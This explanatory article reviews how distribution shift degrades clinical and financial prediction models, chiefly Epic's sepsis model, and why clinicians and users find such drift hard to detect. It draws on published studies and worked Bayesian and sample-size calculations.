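*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of hospital deaths built from the records of seven Toronto hospitals. The paper reports that updating the model whenever a detector found a shift raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1.0, the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Such a collapse is hard to believe, and the figure may be a misprint,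 because the same detector found no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, only in April 2020.

The cancer model probably came closest to failing, because its purpose was to find high-risk patients and it found far fewer of them. Many models built for Covid-19 were also poor, but their flaws were present from the start and so are not evidence of drift. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an overview for clinicians, cites a review of 232 such models that rated almost all of them at high or unclear risk of bias.

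None of these studies describes a doctor or nurse who noticed the change at the time. In several cases nobody on the wards could have, because the Southampton, Munich and German sepsis results come from tests on stored records, and the Amsterdam model ran in the background, where doctors could not see its predictions. Researchers in Amsterdam checked the model's accuracy every month, but with only about 250 visits a month, the AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 without leaving the limits of normal variation, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. At Northwell, a monitoring rule detected the loss of calibration, but it was part of a research project on automatic updating. Even weekly figures for Southampton showed no significant fall in AUROC in the first few weeks of the pandemic, when the change in patients was already obvious.

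The cancer and VA models were in use, so staff had at least a chance to notice a problem. At the VA, however, the number of flagged veterans could not rise, and a case manager with 50 flagged veterans would have seen about seven, instead of nine, be hospitalized or die. The VA deployed this version of the model in January 2019. Kolla and colleagues began their analysis in January 2023 and published it in August 2025, more than four years after the last outcomes they studied.

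## What happens when a sepsis model is used at a new hospital?

A model can face distribution shift on its first day at a new hospital, even if nothing there has changed for years. The hospital's patients may be sicker than those in the training data, which is a covariate shift, or sepsis may be rarer, which is a label shift. Doctors may order blood cultures earlier or later in an illness, so that an order indicates a different risk of sepsis, which is a concept shift. Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals later used it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

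### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic's information sheet gave version 1 of its sepsis model an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In June 2021, Karandeep Singh and his colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model sent an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%.

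The alerts added little to what doctors already knew. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics on time. Almost 7,000 hospitalizations triggered an alert, so about one in 38 of them involved such a patient. Of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed, 60% received timely antibiotics anyway.

Much of the fall in AUROC probably comes from a different definition of sepsis rather than from the move to a new site. Epic had counted every case billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Tests that relied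 on diagnosis codes came closer to Epic's figures. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) found an AUROC of 0.73 at five Colorado hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study by Cull and colleagues that found 0.83.

Epic replied that Michigan had set its alert threshold too low. However, Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. AUROC also does not depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. Epic also objected that the researchers had left out the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model, according to Tech Brew's *Study* (2021). If so, a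 hospital could not expect the untuned model to be as accurate as the information sheet states.

Version 1 may also have depended on local habits. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens says she suspects some of its inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so a model that uses those orders partly repeats their judgment. When Wiens and her colleagues counted only scores from before treatment began, AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In Colorado, scores reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for a first lactate test, a common step when they suspect sepsis. A model that depends on clinicians' orders could lose accuracy at a hospital with identical patients if doctors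 there ordered tests at different times.

### Nine hospitals in one network

Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared the performance of version 1 of the Epic sepsis model across nine hospitals in a single network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This is possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very sick.

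Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each hospital. AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the two lowest values, 0.54 and 0.56, came from the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis. Among the other seven, the sepsis rate was a poor guide to accuracy. One hospital with a rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70, while another with a rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of 0.60. A hospital in this network could not have used its sepsis rate, or a test at a sister hospital, to work out how well the model performed on its own wards.

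Patel and colleagues combined these results with two tests at Michigan and calculated an average AUROC of 0.65. None of the 11 results reached 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. The researchers estimate that 99.7% of the variation reflects real differences between sites rather than chance. But the average covers only two health systems, so it may not represent the hundreds of hospitals that used version 1.

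The same review shows that a model can keep its accuracy when it moves to a new hospital. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts intensive care transfers and deaths, averaged 0.79 in outside tests and 0.80 in Epic's own. Epic's end-of-life model did worse outside, averaging 0.76 compared with 0.89 in Epic's tests.

### Version 2 and borrowed thresholds

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. The model combines many small decision trees, and its developers trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. A hospital can tune the model on data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it.

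The table shows how the model performed at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system. The last row is calculated from the published sepsis rates and PPVs.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
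| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters flagged per 1,000 | about 190 | about 150 | about 85 | about 55 |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would send fewer alerts, which staff might welcome, but it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. If Emory copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more cases but raise more false alarms. Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, which would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three.

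Borrowing another hospital's threshold is risky because a version 2 score is not a probability. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. The same score can therefore correspond to different risks at different hospitals, so each hospital has to check its scores against its own patients' outcomes before it picks a threshold.

One threshold may not suit every patient, even within a single health system. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that a score of 9 gave the best balance between missed cases and false alarms overall, but the best score for patients admitted through the emergency department was 18. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) uses records from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals to argue that the best threshold also depends on how many alerts staff have time to handle. When staff time is short, a model with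 a higher AUROC can produce worse results than one with a lower AUROC.

### What local tuning did and did not fix

Version 2 clearly outperformed version 1, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14% on the same patients at the four health systems. Version 2 also seems to depend less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

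It is unclear how much of this improvement came from tuning, because Epic had also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, and none of the four systems tested an untuned version 2. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested an untuned version 2 at three Boston-area hospitals in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Its AUROC was 0.86, and at a threshold of 25 it caught 62% of cases with a PPV of 14.5%, all within the range of the tuned sites. The tuned model at Mass General Brigham did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.89 and a PPV of 20% when it caught 60% of cases. Tuning may have helped a little, but the two systems also had different patients and slightly different definitions of sepsis.

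Tuttle and colleagues found much weaker performance when they judged the model hour by hour. Most studies use each patient's highest score to judge whether the model ever flagged that person before sepsis began, but a nurse who receives an alert needs to know whether sepsis is likely soon. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the untuned model's average AUROC was only 0.62, and it raised about 24 false alerts for every correct one. Even at the four tuned systems, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

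The model's performance still differed between sites after tuning. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that begins during a hospital stay. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Results from Mass General Brigham support this explanation. The AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

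The mix of visits also affects AUROC. About two thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits by people who went home, and most of them were easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Among people who came through the emergency department and stayed, AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 across all encounters. MetroHealth's 0.92 may partly reflect the same effect, since half of its visits lasted less than about five hours.

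Tuning also cannot supply missing data. In the first hour of a visit, version 2 needs a complete blood count result to give a reliable score. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the sepsis definition within that hour and had no such result, so the researchers excluded them. The threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

Even the measured accuracy of a single tuned model depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three standard definitions. The number of encounters that involved sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 out of 198,494, and AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. That AUROC range is almost as wide as the one across the four health systems, although the model and the patients were the same. A hospital that finds a lower AUROC than another should first check whether both used the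 same definition.

### Who found version 1's weakness?

In the published record, researchers found the model's problems. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, reported in February 2019 that alerts often came late, but that the model was more accurate than the score their hospitals already used. At Michigan, the 2021 study grew out of Singh's work as chair of the governance committee. According to Healthcare Innovation, he became curious about vendors that disclosed little about their tools, and nobody had independently tested the sepsis model. That account includes no complaint from the wards. Michigan's nurses complained in spring 2020 about the number of alerts during the pandemic, but the study used data from before then.

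Some evidence suggests that staff elsewhere had doubts. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarizes a STAT News investigation published a month after the Michigan study. Employees of several major health systems told STAT that the model routinely missed sepsis and often raised false alarms. They may have noticed this long before the study or spoken up because of it, and they were not necessarily doctors or nurses. But some hospitals had already spent at least a year refining the model, so people there must have known before June 2021 that it needed work. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* reports that Epic says it began developing version 2 in February 2021, so the company also seems to have seen room for improvement before the Michigan study.

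The model was weak from the start, so bedside staff had no better period to compare it with. If only 12% of alerts have ever been right, a nurse has no reason to suspect that the model did better where Epic developed it. The missed cases were even less visible, because they produced no alert and most of the patients received antibiotics on time anyway. To find them, someone had to list every patient with sepsis and check the list against the model's scores.

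In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study was published, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organizations still used version 1, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2.

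## Why is shift hard to see in individual cases?

Models make mistakes even when they work as intended, so a single wrong prediction doesn't show that a model has drifted. A sepsis model whose alerts are right 26% of the time sends almost three false alerts for every correct one, even without any shift. Distribution shift changes how often mistakes happen, so detecting it requires comparing frequencies across many cases. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) propose that hospitals monitor AI as they already monitor other parts of care, and note that detecting a lasting shift usually requires a stream of observations rather than separate checks of each one.

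### What one false alert is worth

Suppose the PPV of a sepsis model falls from 26% to 13%. (Wong and colleagues measured these values in Oregon and Michigan, so the real gap was between two hospitals, not two dates.) A nurse thinks there is a 1% chance that this fall has happened, and then she receives an alert that turns out to be false.

The probability that an alert is false is 0.74 without the shift and 0.87 with it. By Bayes' rule, seeing one false alert multiplies the odds of a shift by the likelihood ratio, 0.87/0.74 = 1.18. Odds of 1 to 99 (0.0101) become 0.0119, so the probability of a shift rises from 1% to about 1.2%, and the nurse should be hardly more suspicious than before.

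Ten false alerts in a row would multiply the odds of a shift by about 5 and raise her suspicion from 1% to 5%. But a correct alert halves the odds (0.13/0.26 = 0.5), which cancels more than four false ones. About one alert in eight is still correct after the shift, so her suspicion would grow slowly. The log odds would rise by an average of 0.87 × ln(1.18) + 0.13 × ln(0.5), or about 0.05, per alert. Going from 1% to 50% requires a rise of ln(99), or about 4.6, so it would take roughly 90 alerts.

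People may misjudge the evidence for a shift. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 30 volunteers saw a series of red and blue balls. After each ball, they estimated the chance that the source had switched from a mostly red urn to a mostly blue one. They knew how likely a switch was and how different the urns were. They tended to overreact when each ball was weak evidence and a switch was unlikely, and to underreact when the evidence was strong and a switch was more likely.

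The nurse's situation resembles the one in which people overreacted. The weakest evidence in the experiment had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is stronger than one false alert, and the lowest chance of a switch before each ball was 1%. Some staff may therefore suspect drift after a run of bad alerts that is only weak evidence of it. However, the volunteers knew they were supposed to look for a switch, and a busy nurse may not be looking for one.

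### How many cases it takes

A standard formula gives the number of cases needed to tell an old rate, p₀, from a new one, p₁. The version below is for a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing has changed and detects the change 80% of the time if it has. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for those two percentages.

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

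For a fall in PPV from 0.26 to 0.13, the square roots are 0.439 and 0.336, so the numerator is 0.722 + 0.283 = 1.005. Dividing by 0.13 gives 7.73, and squaring that gives about 60 alerts. Without the shift, about 16 of these alerts would be correct, compared with about 8 after it.

A nurse who sees two alerts a week would need 30 weeks to collect 60, while a hospital that issues 60 a day would need only one day. Both would have to wait for the outcomes, and the nurse would also have to find out and remember what happened to each patient.

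A change in the number of alerts is much easier to notice, and noticing it doesn't require knowing whether any of the alerts was right. Early in the pandemic, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% at the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied. For these rates, the top line of the formula is 0.471 + 0.343 = 0.814. Dividing by the difference of 0.12 gives 6.78, and squaring that gives a required sample of 46 patients, each observed for one day.

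A nurse with five patients on each of three shifts a week would reach 46 in about three weeks. At these alert rates she would see one to three alerts a week, so she would need roughly 30 weeks to notice that PPV had halved. Nurses who compare notes could notice either change sooner, but they would still notice the change in the number of alerts first. This may be why Michigan's nurses complained about overalerting so quickly.

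Both calculations are optimistic because they assume that someone knows the old rate exactly and that the cases are independent. But a patient who triggers an alert on Monday is likely to trigger another on Tuesday.

### Years of drift in intensive care

Real drift can also be smaller than a halving of the PPV. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) used records from a Boston hospital to study what happens when nobody updates a model for years. They trained models on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on patients admitted up to 2019. Four hours after admission, the models predicted death, a long stay, the need for a ventilator, and sepsis within seven days.

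The sepsis model deteriorated most; its AUROC fell by 0.09. The table shows what this means for 100 patients if the model sends an alert whenever predicted risk exceeds 10%.

| Per 100 patients | Model from 2008–2010 on patients of the same years | Same model on patients from 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 11 | 11 |
| Correct alerts | 7 | 6 |
| Missed cases | 4 | 5 |
| False alarms | 25 | 32 |
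| PPV | 22% | 16% |

The comparison uses the same sepsis rate for both periods, so a lower outcome rate cannot explain the fall in PPV, although it largely explained the fall at the VA.

A doctor who used this model would have seen one more missed case and seven more false alarms per 100 patients, with the increase spread over most of a decade. By the formula above, telling a PPV of 22% from one of 16% takes about 270 alerts with known outcomes, or roughly 700 patients. Detecting the rise in missed cases takes about 225 patients with sepsis, or some 2,000 admissions if 11% of patients have sepsis. Few doctors will follow that many patients closely enough to notice, and those who joined the unit in 2015 would have missed the period when the model performed best.

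The study is limited as evidence about human detection. Its models were never used in practice, so nobody had a chance to notice their performance falling. The database also gives dates only in three-year blocks to protect privacy, so Guo and colleagues could not tell how quickly performance fell. This matters because a sudden drop, such as one after a software change, would have been easier to spot than a slow decline.

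### Outcomes that come late

The nurse's 60 alerts are useful only once she knows which were right. That takes hours or days for sepsis, but it can take far longer in finance. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that a payment company may wait 30 to 180 days to learn whether a transaction was fraudulent, and a consumer lender 12 to 36 months to learn whether a loan was repaid. A loan officer who approves a bad loan may change jobs before the borrower defaults.

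Shift is also hard to see in individual cancer screening cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in London, where the AI did not influence care. The researchers had set its thresholds with data from around 2016, and the trial began in late 2023. After two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

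Kelly and colleagues could not yet know how many of those women had cancer. In their earlier test on stored mammograms, finding out had required 39 months of follow-up. They therefore adjusted the thresholds using the recall rate, the share of women flagged for further tests, as a substitute. Like the number of sepsis alerts, the recall rate quickly shows that something is different, but not whether the additional recalls are mistakes. Cancer was also rare, with 73 cases among 9,266 women, and the figures varied so much from week to week that they describe drift as hard to detect in such a population.

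A hospital can check a model's predictions sooner by using an earlier outcome. Feng and colleagues suggest that the owners of a model that predicts 30-day survival could also track how well it predicts five-day survival. This works only if the model's predictions of the early outcome get worse when its predictions of the later one do.

### Treatment that prevents the predicted event

The outcome does not always show whether an alert was right. Suppose a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, staff give fluids, and the pressure stays up. The alert may have been false, or the fluids may have prevented the collapse. The nurse cannot tell which, because she cannot see what would have happened without the fluids.

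Not knowing what would have happened without treatment also distorts the statistics. Suppose 26 of 100 sepsis alerts are for patients who would develop sepsis if nobody acted. If early treatment prevents half of those cases, only 13 of the 100 patients develop sepsis, and the measured positive predictive value (PPV) is 13%. The hospital's records would look the same as if drift had reduced the model's PPV from 26% to 13%, even though the model's accuracy had not changed and it had helped 13 people.

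*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) demonstrated the effect with a published hospital model. The study used real patient records and simulated additional treatment for patients the model had flagged, changing some bad outcomes to good ones. The model's measured AUROC fell significantly as treatment became more frequent and more effective, even though its predictions had not changed. In a separate simulation, measured PPV was off by about 65% when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points. A hospital that relied on such figures might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

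The cleanest solution is to withhold alerts for a random group of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them, but this becomes ethically difficult once staff rely on the alerts. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many events the treatment prevented and correct the accuracy figures. Their correction worked in simulations, but it depends on knowing the treatment's true effect. Hospitals often have to estimate that effect from records in which sicker patients received more treatment.

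### Changes that people cannot see

Some shifts affect parts of the input that people do not use. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, had ten radiologists and five neural networks read the same 720 mammography exams, blurred to varying degrees. In exams with soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring made the networks less confident and worse at separating malignant cases from the rest, but did not affect the radiologists. The networks had been relying on fine detail that radiologists ignore. Blurring made both worse at reading exams with microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that doctors often have to zoom in to see.

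A radiologist could still correct the network's reading of a blurred mass, since the blur doesn't affect her own reading. But she would have little reason to connect the error to the image quality, or to expect the same error in the next patient.

New equipment can cause this kind of change. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) tested a breast cancer model on images from scanners that were not represented in its training data. The model still ranked images well, but its fixed threshold no longer gave the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. A simulated software update that sharpened the images upset the balance immediately. Radiologists might well welcome sharper images without suspecting that the model's threshold no longer worked as intended.

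Neural networks can also detect where an image comes from. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), a network identified 22,050 of 22,062 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health as coming from there. For most regions of an image, that region alone was enough to identify the source. One of the strongest clues was the marker that shows the patient's left or right side, which anyone can see but no doctor would use to diagnose pneumonia. At another hospital system in the study, pneumonia was more common in portable X-rays from the wards (41%) than in those from the emergency department (33%), so a network could use the department to predict pneumonia. Its accuracy could then fall if the hospital moved a machine.

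The problem affects brain scans as well as X-rays. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that a computer can predict which site made a brain scan even from a degraded version of the image, and that the patients' measured characteristics do not explain this.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Some shifts do not change the inputs at all. In an invented example, a bank's model uses only one fact about applicants, whether they are salaried or self-employed. The model is right in world A, but in world B a concept shift has swapped the two groups' risks, perhaps because a large employer is about to close and its former staff's small businesses are thriving.

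| | Applicants | Predicted risk of default | Would default in world A | Would default in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 500 | 2% | 10 | 50 |
| Self-employed | 500 | 10% | 50 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 6% | 60 | 60 |

On the day of the decision, the bank has the same applicants, scores and approvals in both worlds. Any test that uses only this information must behave the same way in both. If it raises a false alarm in 5% of months in world A, it will also raise an alarm in 5% of months in world B, where the model is badly wrong. Making the test more sensitive does not help, because it would raise more alarms in both worlds.

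Solozobov altered the outcomes but not the inputs for 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club, and none of his four monitors changed at all. This was inevitable because none of them used outcomes, but it is a useful warning that a bank's monitoring dashboard can show no change even when outcomes have shifted.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, write that covariate shift is the only kind that can be identified without outcomes. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) adds mixed shifts, in which P(x) and P(y|x) both change. The two statements are compatible if "identify" means more than "detect". A test can detect a mixed shift because the inputs change, but the inputs alone do not show whether their relation to the outcome has changed too. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning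 Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) mentions a partial exception. If a concept shift happens gradually and the inputs change along the way, it may be possible to follow the shift step by step, even when the inputs end up looking as they did at the start.

The difference becomes obvious once outcomes are known. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) paired one set of inputs with two different rules for the outcome. Comparing the inputs revealed no difference, but models trained on the two sets of outcomes used the inputs in clearly different ways. The bank in world B would learn of its mistake when 50 salaried borrowers defaulted instead of 10, which could take one to three years. If it rejected all the self-employed applicants, it would never learn that they had become the safer group.

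A loan officer who sees only the application forms is no better able to detect a shift than the model is, unless she has heard that the applicant's employer is closing.

### Changes that people can notice

Most drift does not produce results absurd enough to stand out in a single case. An additional false sepsis alert, for example, looks like all the earlier ones. A single case can be strong evidence if it would almost never occur while the system was working, as when the Boston reminders suggested a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. If such a suggestion appears once in 100,000 records when the software works and once in 10 when it is broken, the likelihood ratio is 10,000, and one record raises a 1% suspicion that the software is broken to 99%.

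Large changes also take fewer cases to detect. If PPV fell from 26% to 2%, ten false alerts in a row would be enough to meet the same standards as before, since such a run has a 5% probability without the change and 82% with it. The nurse with two alerts a week would need five weeks instead of 30. An abrupt change is also easier to notice, because she can compare this month with last month instead of having to remember how the model performed years ago.

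People have their clearest advantage when they can identify what changed. Feng and colleagues point out that hospitals can anticipate some shifts, such as new policies announced in advance, and recommend that the staff who monitor models subscribe to the relevant mailing lists. In the earlier example, someone who knows that the laboratory has just replaced a test might initially put the probability of drift at 30% instead of 1%. If PPV has halved, it then takes an average of about 17 alerts, rather than 90, for that probability to reach 50%.

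This advantage extends to changes that nobody can see in the data. The staff of a screening clinic know when a new mammography machine arrived, even if its images seem normal to them. An analyst who knows which machine took each image can compare the machines' recall rates. In the earlier test by Kelly and colleagues on stored mammograms, the AI flagged 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on its successor.

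## Do people trust a model less outside its training range?

People who have not noticed a distribution shift could still limit the damage by trusting the model less on cases unlike its training data. Researchers have tested whether people do this by training a model on one kind of case and asking people to use it on another. The results depend on the task. People agreed with a model less on cases unlike its training data when they predicted crime, but more when they guessed professions.

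### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, ran the same experiment on three tasks. The tasks were to predict whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and which of five professions, such as surgeon or teacher, a person held, based on a short online biography. The researchers trained the two crime models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and the profession model only on biographies of at least 281 characters, so younger defendants and shorter biographies were outside the models' training range.

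Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online, who each judged 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases. One sixth worked without AI. The others saw the model's predictions and explanations while they practised, and some also saw them during the test. The table shows how often the models were right and how often the people working without AI were right. On the crime tasks, random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

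| Task | People, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, familiar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest or missed court date | 60.9% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending within two years | 60.0% | 54.5% | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 68.4% | 84.1% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, every group did worse than the model alone, whether or not it had the model's help. On unfamiliar cases, some groups beat the model on the crime tasks, but the margins were small and not statistically significant. On the profession task, every group still did worse.

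People caught up with the model on the crime tasks because the model got worse. In the first task, the model's accuracy fell by 13 points on young defendants, while the accuracy of people working without AI fell by 5. Both were then only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, so people had little to gain by overriding the model. The researchers had also chosen the age limits to make the model's accuracy fall as much as possible, which gave people an unusually good chance of beating it.

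Participants agreed with the crime models less often on unfamiliar cases, including when the model was wrong. This drop is not all evidence of caution, because agreement would fall somewhat even if people never saw the model's predictions. On a yes-or-no question, a person and a model agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, expected agreement on the first task is 0.609 × 0.684 + 0.391 × 0.316 = 54% on familiar cases and 0.559 × 0.550 + 0.441 × 0.450 = 51% on unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues describe the observed difference as large, so this effect probably explains only part of it.

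In the profession task, people agreed with the model more on short biographies, although the model was less accurate on them. People without AI did better on short biographies than on long ones, so a case can be unfamiliar to a model and easy for a person. Short texts also contain fewer clues, so people and the model may often have relied on the same ones.

Participants may have disagreed with a model for reasons other than the shift. The interface showed the model's prediction and the facts behind it, but did not mark cases outside the model's training range. When Liu and colleagues asked 15 students to think aloud in a pilot study, the students tended to disagree when the model's explanation contradicted their intuitions. One rejected a prediction because a drug offence seemed minor. In the main experiment, some participants could change a defendant's age or record and see how the prediction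 changed. They were more likely than the other participants to find the model's help useful, but no more accurate. They also focused more on age and race, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

### More reliance where the model does worse

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, also studied how people rely on models under covariate shift. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, report that Chiang and Yin found people relied on the model more on unfamiliar cases, where it performed worse. This conflicts with the results of the crime tasks but resembles those of the profession task, so the difference may have more to do with the tasks than with the two research teams.

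*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) offers one possible explanation. When people get little feedback on a model's accuracy, they judge it by how often its predictions match their own on cases they feel sure about. They could come to trust a model this way on easy, familiar cases and keep trusting it on unfamiliar ones, where they are less able to spot its mistakes. The students in the pilot study felt more confident about professions than about crime, so they had more chances to see the model's predictions match their own. The reasons given by the crime models seemed wrong to them, which would have made those models harder to trust. This explanation fits the results, but it is a conjecture.

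A developer's reported accuracy can also keep people trusting a model after a shift. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes large experiments in which laypeople's trust depended on both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. A shift makes the stated figure out of date, and people can correct their impression only after they learn the outcomes of enough cases.

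Liu and colleagues tested simple linear models with crowdworkers rather than judges or recruiters. Professionals may better understand why a case is unusual, and studies of clinicians test this more directly.

### Corrections that are too similar

When a model predicts a number, people have to decide how far to change it as well as whether to agree with it. Suppose a bank's model underestimates losses by $2,000 on familiar loans and by $10,000 on unfamiliar ones. An analyst who notices that the model is too optimistic and adds $6,000 to every prediction will overestimate losses by $4,000 on the familiar loans and underestimate them by $4,000 on the unfamiliar ones.

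DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues call this naive adjusting in *Warnings and Endorsements*, and tested for it in an online experiment. Some participants corrected an AI's predictions on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases, while others saw only one kind. Those who saw the mixture made corrections that were too similar across the two kinds. On average, their predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible ones than those of people who saw only one kind, or about two and a half times as far.

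In a second experiment, the researchers added a warning when a case's values lay outside the training data, or an endorsement when they lay inside it. Warnings reduced the error by 35% on average, endorsements by 28%, and both together by 49%. If the same 49% reduction applied to the first experiment, it would remove most of the extra error made by people given mixed cases, but their errors would still be 24% to 41% larger than those of people given only one kind. In a third experiment, the messages also worked when some cases were only slightly outside the training range.

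The messages help because a computer detects the shift and the person only has to respond, so they depend on the shift being visible in the inputs. In the earlier example of the bank whose salaried and self-employed applicants had swapped risk levels, every applicant would still fall inside the training range and receive an endorsement.

A graded warning also affected how people used health apps. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021), a model that classifies skin lesions labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. Software that compares new inputs with the training data identified unfamiliar ones with over 95% accuracy in most tests. The researchers turned the software's output into a confidence score, and participants relied on results with a high score and disregarded those with a low one.

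Disregarding a result is clearly right when someone has photographed a face, but less clearly right when the images are only somewhat different. The skin model was correct on 92% of images similar to its training images and on 74% of images from another collection. If all the images in that collection received low scores, a person who ignored the model's results on them would discard almost three correct results for every wrong one.

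General warnings about AI errors can also help. In three experiments in a medical setting, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by Vicente and Matute, found that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. But a general warning does not identify the cases where the model is likely to be wrong. The analyst might then add $8,000 to every loan instead of $6,000, which would improve the estimates for unfamiliar loans but worsen them for the rest.

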